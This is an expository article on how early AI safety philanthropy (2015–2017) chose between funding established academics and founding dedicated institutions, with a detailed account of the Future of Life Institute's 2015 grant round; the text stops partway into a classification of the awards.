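# Funding established academics or building dedicated safety institutions: early AI safety philanthropy and its results

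## What were the two strategies, and who paid for them?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Before 2015 hardly anyone paid for such work. Between 2015 and 2017 a handful of donors made the first large grants, following two strategies. One was to spread modest sums across university researchers with established research programmes, with each grant paying for a single proposed project. The other was to fund dedicated institutions, both university centres and independent nonprofits, whose stated purpose was to reduce the risks from AI.

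### The field in 2015

The term "AI safety" had a narrow sense and a wide one. The narrow sense was used by a small circle of people worried about machines far more capable than humans, and its best-known statement was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's deliberately crude scenarios, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy, which later became the largest funder in the field, published a write-up in 2015 called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The write-up describes the worry as being that such a system would pursue exactly the goal its makers gave it and that the goal would be a bad one, not that the system would misunderstand them.

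The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) uses the wide sense. The institute (FLI) was a Boston nonprofit then run by volunteers, and an RFP, or request for proposals, is an open call for researchers to compete for funding on a stated subject. FLI invited work on verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), security against tampering, human control of systems already in operation, legal liability, autonomous weapons and the labour market. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but near-term problems qualified if solving them looked like a first step. A specialist in software verification could therefore apply in good faith even if they found the paperclip story far-fetched.

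Estimates of the field's size depend on how it is defined. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) covers only organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines. It estimates that they spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Estimated spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. Most of the 2015 increase came from growth at MIRI and from the first industry researchers, because the estimates assume that winners of FLI grants spent nothing until 2016.

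Headcounts are less reliable. The model in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 50 full-time equivalents for 2015, but it counts each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding. A reader who was around at the time guessed at most 30, and the analyst conceded that 50 was too high. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* repeats Benjamin Todd's figure of about 30 for 2017. A few dozen is probably the right order of magnitude. MIRI had the largest technical group anywhere at the end of 2016, with only seven research fellows.

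### The donors

The first big gift came out of a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 for about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and specialists in economics, law and ethics. Conn (2015) recalls in *2015*, FLI's own review of its year, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter was mild enough that signing it proved little, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, said it was uncertain how many signatories thought loss of control was a problem worth researching.

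This persuaded Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who promised FLI $10 million for a research programme at the close of the meeting. The donation was announced publicly on 15 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised, reported that most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as law and economics (CSER, 2015). FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants.

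Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the second donor. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and had named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015. Its staff read the applications to FLI as they arrived and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The money helped partly by loosening Musk's terms, which required FLI to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years. Under those terms, every one-year or two-year project would have left money unspent in the later years. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and began to give much more.

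The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports academic research, paid for a new centre at Cambridge. The older organisations had relied on private donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and later co-founded CSER and FLI. According to Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of this philanthropy, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the investor Peter Thiel was for a time MIRI's lead donor.

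The main grants and pledges, in order of date:

- **January 2015.** Musk promises FLI $10 million.
- **July 2015.** FLI announces awards to 37 teams, worth about $7 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution. They include $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre.
- **December 2015.** The Leverhulme Trust awards £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. In the same month Musk and other donors pledge $1 billion to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.
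- **August 2016.** Open Philanthropy gives about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.
- **March 2017.** Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million.
- **October 2017.** Open Philanthropy grants MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

OpenAI fits awkwardly among the safety institutions because its stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence as well as to make it beneficial. Including it changes any funding total considerably, because the $30 million grant alone was more than four times FLI's entire first round.

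### How a project grant works

The principal investigator on a project grant is the researcher who writes the proposal and is responsible for the work. Under the rules in its *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent the money to the investigator's institution, where administrators paid it out. An investigator at a university needed the department head's signature and a host in the department whose own post would outlast the grant. The money could cover salaries for students and postdoctoral researchers, the professor's summer pay and release from teaching, and modest amounts of travel and equipment. FLI expected most project grants to total between $100,000 and $500,000 over two or three years.

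The university also keeps a share of the grant for buildings and administration, known as overhead. FLI capped overhead at 15 percent, which is low for an American research university. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy they did not know whether to negotiate this with their institution.

If a university keeps 15 percent of a $300,000 award over three years, the remaining $85,000 a year pays for one junior researcher or perhaps two students. AI Impacts used $300,000 as a very loose estimate of what a company spent on one safety researcher in a single year, including computing. Much of the appeal of funding established academics is that the professor adds almost nothing to the cost, because the university already pays the professor's salary. The funder also benefits from a laboratory, a reputation and a supply of doctoral students that others spent decades building.

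FLI did not guarantee funding for all three years. A committee read each annual report and could stop, cut, continue or increase the grant, and the work had to stay within the spirit of the original proposal. When the grant ends, the professor still has a post, a laboratory and usually several other lines of research. Whether the professor continues to work on safety depends on their interest and on who pays for the next student.

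The corresponding danger is that researchers relabel work they would have done anyway as safety research to win a grant. FLI anticipated this and told applicants it would not fund what it called ["fishing for money"](#).

### How support for an institution works

Institutional support funds an organisation that can decide what to work on. FLI offered a version of this in 2015 alongside the project grants, with $500,000 to $1.5 million to establish an AI policy centre that would organise and direct research and pass money on to others. The purest form is general support, which is not tied to any particular work. *Future of Life Institute General Support* describes a small grant of this kind, in which Open Philanthropy gave FLI itself $100,000 towards a year's operating costs.

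Most of this money pays salaries, including those of a director and staff who work only on safety. The director can drop a research question that turns out badly and hire people to work on a better one without writing a new proposal. Funders often intend the money to help an institution grow. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the FLI award as enabling FHI to become the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

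An institution has to recruit before it can do much, however, and AI Impacts warned in early 2017 that slow hiring at the new university centres would limit spending across the field. An institution also depends more on renewal than a professor does, because it may lose its staff when a grant ends, whereas a professor loses a student or a postdoc. The grants to FHI and to the winners of FLI's project money were due to run out at about the same time, in 2018, and AI Impacts feared a "funding cliff".

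A university centre gets the university's name and access to its students, but has to follow university rules on hiring, pay and spending. An independent organisation sets its own rules, but has no parent body to support it through a bad year.

### Two choices behind the two strategies

The phrase "academics or institutions" combines two decisions that a funder can make separately, who receives the money and what it pays for. The recipient may be an established academic, with a university post and a research programme older than any safety funding, or someone already committed to safety. The grant may pay for a project or an organisation. Donors made grants of all four combinations within two years of the Puerto Rico conference.

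| | Money for a project | Money for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Established academic** | Tom Dietterich, Oregon State University: AI systems that act cautiously when they meet something their designers did not foresee (FLI, from 2015) | Stuart Russell, Berkeley: Center for Human-Compatible AI (Open Philanthropy, from 2016) |
| **Already committed to safety** | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI: simple models and mathematical foundations for AI that stays aligned with human interests (FLI, from 2015) | Nick Bostrom, Oxford: strategic AI research centre, jointly with Cambridge (FLI, from 2015) |

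Three of the four examples are awards from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, so even the funding round that represents the first strategy mixed the two. Its only centre grant accounted for more than a fifth of the money.

The usual comparison is between Dietterich's cell and Bostrom's, which differ in both respects. If Bostrom's centre did more for safety than Dietterich's project, the reason could be that organisations last longer than projects, or that people who already cared about safety kept working on it. Comparing cells in the same row or column comes closer to separating these explanations, though the amounts of money still differ widely.

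Some cases are borderline. Bostrom was also a professor, but he belongs in the lower row because these risks were already the focus of his research. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, goes in the upper row because of his long career in mainstream AI, but a grant hardly had to win him over. He had voiced concerns much like Bostrom's and was on CSER's advisory board before anyone funded his centre. Fallenstein's grant was formally for a project, but it went to a nonprofit that did only this kind of work, where project money and general support pay for much the same people. The same was true on a smaller scale of AI Impacts, whose $49,310 from FLI was formally a project grant but, together with $8,700 from FHI, kept a part-time researcher employed for about a year.

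### Lasting capacity

The donors wanted more than papers. Open Philanthropy expected the full benefits of the 2015 round to come from the long-term development of the field, so it doubted that it could confidently judge how well the projects were doing. Lasting capacity is a better measure of that aim than the number of papers. It includes the people, organisations and training routes still producing safety work after the original grant has ended.

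People count if they still do safety research, whoever employs them. An organisation counts if it is still open and still works on safety. Training routes are the regular ways newcomers become safety researchers, such as a fellowship or a doctoral supervisor who takes students on the subject every year. These routes are easy to overlook, but they may matter most over a decade because they keep adding researchers without a donor having to make a new decision each time.

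A grant can achieve one aim and fail at another. By early 2017 several key researchers had left MIRI, FHI and FLI for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which weakened those organisations without necessarily removing anyone from the field. AI Impacts also expected that people trained on FLI's projects would soon be free to join the larger centres. Where that happened, a professor's project grant had paid for the training, but the researcher would later be counted as an institution's employee.

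## Why did funders in 2015 and 2016 favour one strategy or the other?

Few people at the time argued for one strategy against the other, and the same person often saw reasons for both. Daniel Dewey helped FLI run its 2015 grant round while a research fellow at FHI, then led Open Philanthropy's AI grants. In 2017 he made the clearest argument for working through academics, but in late 2016 MIRI had listed him among the outsiders who recommended donating to it.

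### The case for established academics

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) argued that academic AI and machine learning already had the skilled people needed for alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. Funders therefore had to interest these people in the subject, but not train them from scratch. He gave priority to how a system could learn what people want when that is hard to measure, and how to keep a system reliable in situations unlike its training. Both problems were close to what machine learning researchers already did. At an Open Philanthropy workshop for grantees and possible grantees, Dewey found that they took to the problems quickly, with ideas near their earlier work. This closeness also makes it easy for researchers to relabel existing work as alignment research.

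In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, who later won one of FLI's grants, suggested that AI researchers might not be especially suited to safety questions. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who might not have known whether it would be used in record-breaking cars or bombers. The analogy is about how society uses a technology, so it gives a good reason not to leave policy to computer scientists, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can make a system reliable.

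It was less clear whether AI researchers wanted to work on safety. By May 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not know well and had held 25. Most of the researchers sounded supportive, but most had also spent little time thinking about the risks, so their support was weak evidence that they would work on the problem. The sample also probably overstates support in the field, because a few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk.

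Established academics could also make the subject respectable. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell said that the idea of advanced machines harming society had long been confined to science fiction and a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. Some experts saw any such warning as a technophobic attack on their field. A warning from a senior professor in the same field is harder to dismiss, and Musk's gift is the best evidence that this mattered. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published, he gave the leading researchers' support for safety work as his reason for donating.

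But the gift is evidence that endorsements are valuable, and we can learn little from it about the project grants it later paid for. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) claims that the institute helped the movement for beneficial AI "go mainstream", but an organisation's annual report is not a neutral assessment of its own programme. Respect for safety in the broad sense also does little to address the narrower worry about losing control of very capable machines.

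Another reason to fund professors was that they train students. Dewey thought that a new research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet, and that it is hard to get any of these without the others. He expected much of the best work to come from doctoral students. Even if powerful AI arrived soon, he thought that finding students who already had most of the skills was among the best ways to prepare experts in time. However, a student paid through a professor's grant usually works on what interests the professor, and by 2017 Dewey was planning to fund some students directly.

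Another hope was that academics would bring in public money. Dietterich thought that grants would probably raise interest among academics, and that in the long run it would help to interest the National Science Foundation (NSF), a key funder of American AI research. He also observed that funding agencies tended to care less about safety than about making AI systems more capable. Russell envisaged about a dozen researchers going on a retreat for a week or two to work out a technical framework, then spending a few years publishing it and getting useful results. They might then win support from the NSF or from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that either agency would provide money before that point.

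If he was right, FLI's 37 awards came early in the sequence. FLI had published a list of research priorities with its call for proposals, but the list didn't give researchers a framework for building on each other's results. Public money was still uncertain two years later. When Open Philanthropy decided on its Berkeley grant in 2016, Russell had applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy's staff chose not to wait for the answer, partly because such grants were so competitive.

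The last argument was uncertainty about which research would matter. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls confident expectations premature and gives this as a reason to support experts from many backgrounds. The grant round was also the first openly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, which made it an unusual chance to shape the field at its start.

Spreading the money works as a hedge only if the right directions are among the applications. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and suspected that some strong applicants had withdrawn. Deep learning went on to dominate AI, so this was a serious gap in a portfolio meant to cover the possibilities.

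Established researchers can also apply to other funders. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, which lowers the counterfactual value of funding them. But its staff said this was far from clear for most of the projects, and that turning away talented applicants might have put them off the subject altogether. The second point is reasonable but hard to check, because we can't observe what those applicants would have done if they had been rejected.

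### The case for dedicated institutions

In a May 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, which he led, was making AI risk a major priority. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Most of the existing safety organisations had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, and few of their staff had substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

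Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles, and did not conclude that donors should bypass universities. But he thought that the culture and institutions of these researchers' fields gave them little incentive to take such roles. Most of the case for dedicated institutions rests on this claim about incentives. Russell had made a similar point in 2014, when he listed the reasons his colleagues neglected long-term risks: most experts worked on problems relevant to the near future, and abstract questions would take time from projects already under way. Someone employed to work only on safety has no other projects to take time from, while a project grant pays for some of a professor's time but does not change what the department rewards.

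Organisations that work on AI safety full time can become isolated from the mainstream. MIRI and FHI had already done so for years, but Karnofsky still found few people in such organisations with mainstream experience, and their independence had not been enough to attract mainstream researchers. He also warned that pushing particular lines of research without the support of leading researchers could make people take work on the risks less seriously.

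Freedom from academic publishing had a similar drawback. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) expected demand for safety work to grow as AI systems became more powerful. He also expected short-term incentives to pull researchers towards near-term problems, or towards long-term problems with a near-term version, so that donations would do more for the questions left over. An organisation that does not need to produce regular conference papers can work on those questions, but if it publishes less, outsiders have less peer review to help them judge its work.

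Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it set up its own review of five of the institute's best results from 2015 and 2016. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. The review likened the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Cotton-Barratt thought this comparison unfair, because putting a problem into technical terms can take most of the effort and progress is slower where there is no established field to build on. He may well have been right about MIRI, but a donor without strong technical advisers would have had no good way to tell.

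Dedicated institutions also have their own incentives. Karnofsky feared that people he paid to think and talk about the misuse of AI would want as much attention for it as possible, and might provoke premature regulation.

Institutions have the advantage of being easy for newcomers to find. Open Philanthropy expected the Berkeley centre to make it much easier for interested researchers to learn about safety, discuss it with others and consider a career in it. A professor's laboratory can do this too, but only for the few students it admits and only while the professor stays interested. The centre was also meant to secure a place for safety within machine learning, which is the respectability argument again. A university centre under a well-known professor appealed in large part because it promised some of the benefits of both strategies.

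Funders also considered whether the work they supported would last. Karnofsky believed that one of the things philanthropy does best is to give steady support while fields and institutions grow, and that this means choosing groups more for their leadership and mission than for any immediate plan. Open Philanthropy staff also thought that Russell would recruit more easily if he had long-term funding. But a long-lived programme can outlast its usefulness, as Open Philanthropy had found in its reading on the history of foundations. Its *Philanthropy's Success Stories* gives the example of the National Merit Scholarship Corporation, which dates from 1955, when 38 percent of the most intelligent young Americans were not going to college. Decades later, its $2,500 awards were small beside the cost of tuition and no longer seemed to affect who could attend.

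### Technical research and policy

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating technical research and policy together. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to work on technical problems, and more institutions to work on policy and strategy, such as how governments and companies should respond to very powerful AI. Dewey made the same division a year later. He thought alignment fit naturally within machine learning, but he knew of no academic field whose members combined geopolitics, the history of technology and a working knowledge of AI. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", and it was funding FHI and a few experiments.

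FLI had made a similar distinction in 2015, when it reserved its centre grants for policy and forecasting. Donors seem to have funded professors where a discipline already contained the right people and founded centres where no discipline did, though none of them stated this as a rule.

The Berkeley centre is an exception, because its work was technical. Open Philanthropy funded it partly because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks than Russell, and partly because of an argument from history.

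### The historical argument for centres

In its write-up of the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy described founding academic centres as "a very common part" of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields, but called this an impression from an investigation still in progress.

Even if the impression was accurate, it does not show that centres help. If nine in ten successful fields had centres, but so did nine in ten failed fields, a donor would learn nothing from the first figure. Testing the premise requires a comparison with fields that philanthropists tried and failed to build.

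Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, almost certainly conducted the investigation. He announced the results in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) in April 2017, eight months after the Berkeley grant. He had chosen his eight cases mainly for how closely they resembled AI safety in mid-2016 and for the quality of the available histories. He studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warned that his impressions of the other cases were even more likely to be mistaken.

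Bioethics is the best example for the defenders of centres. According to Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment began in the 1960s to raise ethical questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up full-time, many at new centres that foundations helped fund. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the most influential documents in the field. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, had probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

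He also thought that the funders "got lucky". American doctors had neglected medical ethics, which left room for outsiders to take it over. European medical societies kept their authority over the subject, and on the account that Muehlhauser found most convincing, aspiring bioethicists there remained second-tier. The American pioneers' position was closer to that of MIRI or FHI in 2015 than to that of a Berkeley computer scientist, so the best case for centres offers little support for putting a mainstream professor in charge of one.

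Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse law, had a different history. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, taught economics to law professors in seminars lasting several weeks, and set up the subject's first law-school centre, at Miami. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes, and sometimes whole centres, at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, eight more schools followed between 1986 and 1989. But by the 1980s the subject was already entering the mainstream of academic law, partly because Manne had taught so many established professors, and the later centres consolidated that success.

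The centres' effect on geriatrics is impossible to isolate because the John A. Hartford Foundation also funded doctoral students, training, curricula and much else. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, some with disappointing results. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through many small donors, without a comparable programme of academic centres.

Muehlhauser's cases included two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (proposed tiny machines that would build things atom by atom). Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser was very uncertain how much this had mattered, since the central claims of both fields may be unfeasible. If it did matter, safety organisations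 have good reason to stay on friendly terms with AI researchers. These cases do not test whether centres help a field grow, because he did not compare how many centres the slow fields and the successful ones had.

The way he found cases also favoured successes. One source was a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving" foundation initiatives, and Open Philanthropy had complained that the lack of failure stories severely limited the book's usefulness. A separate study of a Washington think tank had the same bias, because Karnofsky (2016), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, gave the think tank's apparent success as a reason for choosing it.

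Muehlhauser's own conclusion was more modest than the premise in the Berkeley write-up. He found that the obvious ways of building an academic field often work, including centres, professorships, fellowships and requests for proposals. This gives mild support to both strategies. His main source on the conservative legal movement, a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, is just as balanced. Teles found that change had come from new organisations, while existing ones changed much later if at all, but also that successful patrons had funded a variety of efforts and learned from the results.

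### A donor's change of mind

On 30 November 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in effective altruism, published his reasons for giving his own money to MIRI for the first time. Two or three years earlier, he had thought it important for AI safety to engage much more with mainstream AI research and become an academic field that attracted many researchers. MIRI's abstract work had seemed less urgent to him, though he thought it might matter eventually.

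Cotton-Barratt's opinion of MIRI's approach had hardly changed, although he thought the institute now explained its work better. But he saw that others were now quickly building the mainstream field, which he believed was short of people more than money. MIRI had people it could hire and had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this difference favoured MIRI by a factor of perhaps 5 to 20 for donors giving money rather than labour, but said he was very unsure of the number.

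He was not convinced that MIRI's research agenda, or any other, would solve the problem, so he wanted a portfolio. Because MIRI's share of all safety work was shrinking, an extra donation there seemed more valuable to him than before. The argument for many small bets now favoured a dedicated institution. Muehlhauser replied that he had also given to MIRI that year, for very similar reasons, and stressed that he had taken no part in Open Philanthropy's decision on its own grant.

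Cotton-Barratt objected to his own choice that MIRI might hire researchers who would otherwise do more important safety work elsewhere. He answered that their backgrounds often did not suit research based on machine learning. If so, the two strategies drew on partly different people, and Dewey's claim that machine learning already contained the necessary talent was true only of the kind of safety research that machine learning researchers do. The case for MIRI also depended on other donors continuing to fund mainstream safety research, which Cotton-Barratt expected for at least another year or two.

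## How did the 2015 Future of Life Institute round choose its projects, and who received the money?

The year before, Cotton-Barratt had himself won a $119,670 FLI grant to model where extra spending on AI safety would do the most good. The money went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity rather than a university. Several other awards also went to people outside established academic research, so anyone who wants to use the round as a test of funding professors needs to count how many winners were professors.

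### The call for proposals

FLI published its call in January 2015, the month of Musk's promise, and set 1 March as the deadline for initial proposals. Researchers had at most about six weeks to propose a project on a subject few of them had worked on.

At this stage FLI asked only for a summary of 300 to 500 words for a project (up to 1,000 for a centre), a rough budget and a curriculum vitae. It told applicants they did not need earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted to attract people who had not had the chance to work on it. But reviewers had only about a page of text and the applicant's record in other work to judge by, which probably favoured people with long records.

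Reviewers had to judge proposals by their expected benefit per dollar. The Future of Life Institute listed eight factors to weigh, including originality, the chance of opening up new lines of research, the team's qualifications and how a grant might help someone's career. It also wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, and warned that suitable projects would generally be poor candidates for funding from the NSF, DARPA or a company. Professors who followed this guidance would have had to propose something outside the work that usually won them grants.

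FLI expected roughly half the money to go to computer science, 20 percent to policy, 15 percent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent to education, though it did not fix these shares in advance. In the end, conferences and education together got less than 7 percent, while one policy centre got 22 percent.

### From 300 applications to 37 awards

About 300 applicants requested about $100 million in total. On 30 March the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that its reviewers had invited about 75 applicants, roughly the strongest quarter, to submit full proposals by 17 May.

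A full proposal could run to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, and had to include a detailed budget and three suggested referees. Applicants also had to list their other funding and explain how the work fitted into their existing research programme. Reviewers could use this information to spot research that would happen without the grant, but only among applicants who had passed the first stage.

Under FLI's rules, outside experts reviewed these proposals in confidence, and a panel then ranked them and adjusted budgets where necessary. The panel met in late June, and FLI announced the 37 winning teams on 1 July. About one in eight applicants won funding, as did about half of those invited to the second stage.

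The institute granted a smaller share of the money requested than these odds suggest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the applicants asked for $105 million, or about $350,000 each. Excluding the one centre, the average award was about $145,000.

### Pressure for small budgets

On the advice of its first-round reviewers, FLI emailed the finalists to ask them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". It explained that the panel would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. FLI expected requests for $250,000 to have a much higher success rate than requests for $500,000, with another significant rise at $100,000. Open Philanthropy, which published the email, summarized the advice as meaning that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

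FLI argued that its grants went further than federal ones because it limited overhead to 15 percent. If a university keeps 15 percent of a $250,000 grant, the researcher has $212,500 to spend. At a university that kept a third of a federal grant, the researcher would need a grant of about $319,000 to have the same amount. FLI also suggested that applicants might benefit from starting with a small grant and using its success to win a follow-up grant, which it hoped to offer soon. It did not announce its second round until July 2018, and that round covered a narrower range of subjects.

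The awards were accordingly small. Ten of the 32 research projects received less than $100,000, the approximate minimum in the original call, and the median was about $130,000. Seven received exactly $200,000, probably because the panel set a limit or because applicants made the same guess about what it would accept.

The Open Philanthropy Project's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that staff were surprised by how little many of the projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the staff would have expected one graduate student to cost. This weakens the argument that funding professors trains new researchers, because a professor with a grant of that size needed other money to support even one student.

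The small sums may also have led good applicants to withdraw. Open Philanthropy spoke to several who were considering it because the proposals took so much work for so little money. All of them stayed in, but some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the two stages, and Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask why.

It suspected that these withdrawals partly explained the shortage of deep learning projects. The clearest deep learning project among the winners was Fuxin Li's at Georgia Tech, which received $121,642 to work out when a deep network is about to make a mistake. Kaj Sotala, an independent researcher, received $20,000 for work that included testing whether deep learning systems could acquire moral concepts as people do. Together, the two grants made up about 2 percent of the money. The withdrawals are a plausible explanation, since a well-funded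 deep learning laboratory had little reason to write 15 pages for a chance at $100,000, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Musk's yearly limit

Musk's terms spread his $6 million evenly over three years, which made short projects awkward to fund. A two-year project costing $200,000, for example, would use none of the third year's $2 million.

Besides Open Philanthropy's grant, budget changes eased the problem. Howie Lempel, the programme officer who followed the round for Open Philanthropy, helped redesign the budgets to fit the three-year limit. Many applicants with shorter projects agreed to spread the work over a longer period. Open Philanthropy estimated that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without Lempel's help.

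Because of the way FLI received its money, it also had to pay multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for grantees to plan their work and get their universities to approve new hires, since a professor can't safely promise a doctoral student three years of pay from a one-year grant.

### What Open Philanthropy changed

Open Philanthropy influenced both which projects won and how many. Around May, it told FLI that it planned to contribute at least $1 million, and it took part in the selection while deciding on the exact amount. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also joined FLI's review panel.

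Amodei argued for 11 first-round proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would not otherwise have reached the second stage. Ten advanced. The panel funded four and rejected four, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's involvement had probably helped. This is modest evidence, because he also seems to have attended the panel's later meetings, and four in ten is slightly below the success rate for all finalists.

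When Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its $1,186,000 grant, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the bar for funding. Eight project grants of average size would cost $1.19 million, almost exactly what it gave. Some of the eight might still have won without this money if FLI had cut the other grants to make room for them.

Open Philanthropy has not named the eight projects or said whether they include any of the four that Amodei rescued. It supplied only about a sixth of the funds, but if all eight projects depended on its money, its involvement accounts for eight to twelve of the awards, or roughly a fifth to a third of the total.

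The collaboration was sometimes awkward because FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's help in finding weak proposals but also wanted its money, which gave FLI a reason to make the proposals look good. Before the first cut, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of its reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied.

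They were still pleased with the final choices and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. Lempel later concluded that taking part had been worth the money, but was less confident it had been worth his time.

### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy's staff were not well placed to judge whether the panel had treated the safety community fairly, because many of them belonged to its social circle. They disclosed this at the time. Dewey, who helped run the round, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had worked at FHI, as had some of the applicants. MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and another applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Dewey supplied many of the judgments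 in Open Philanthropy's assessment of the round.

FLI itself had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which announced that it would share the round's only centre grant with FHI. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI, and Musk advised CSER.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism submitted two proposals each. Three awards went to projects listed under their names, a far higher success rate than the one in eight for all applicants. Favouritism could explain this, but so could experience, since these applicants had been thinking about the subject for years and most of their competitors had been given six weeks. Expert reviewers who did not know the applicants would also have been hard to find in a field with a few dozen full-time researchers. The rejected proposals remain confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any were better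 than the funded ones.

### Seven million dollars or six and a half?

The donors made $7,186,000 available, $6 million from Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy. On the day of the announcement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark (2015), gave the planned total as about $7 million over three years in *And the winners are…*. His message in FLI's annual report puts the figure at $7.1 million, but the individual awards listed at the back of that report add up to $6,704,830. The archive page for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients.

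FLI has not explained why the figures differ, but they most likely come from different stages. The $7 million was a planned amount, while the list gives the amount the panel recommended for each team. The $6.5 million may be what FLI finally paid, since it could cut or stop a grant after each annual report. Only the list divides the money by recipient, so any classification has to rely on it.

### Classifying the awards

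The list contains 32 research projects, one centre, and four grants for conferences or education. It gives each leader's institution, which is a useful starting point but can mislead, because some people at universities were students or were running programmes for outside organisations. It is better to classify each grant, whatever its form, by who was going to do the work.

Under this rule, an award counts as going to an established academic if its leader had a research post at a university or academic laboratory and a research programme that began before any safety funding. It counts as going to a university centre if its leader worked at a dedicated safety institution inside a university. Independent organisations are nonprofits outside the universities that were already concerned with AI risk. A few students and independent researchers fit none of these categories.

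| Recipient | Awards | Amount | Share of money | Share without the joint centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established academics | 24 | $3,976,013 | 59.3% | 76.4% |
| University centres | 2 | $1,727,212 | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Independent organisations | 6 | $718,787 | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| Students and independent researchers | 5 | $282,818 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% | 100% |

The leaders in each group were:

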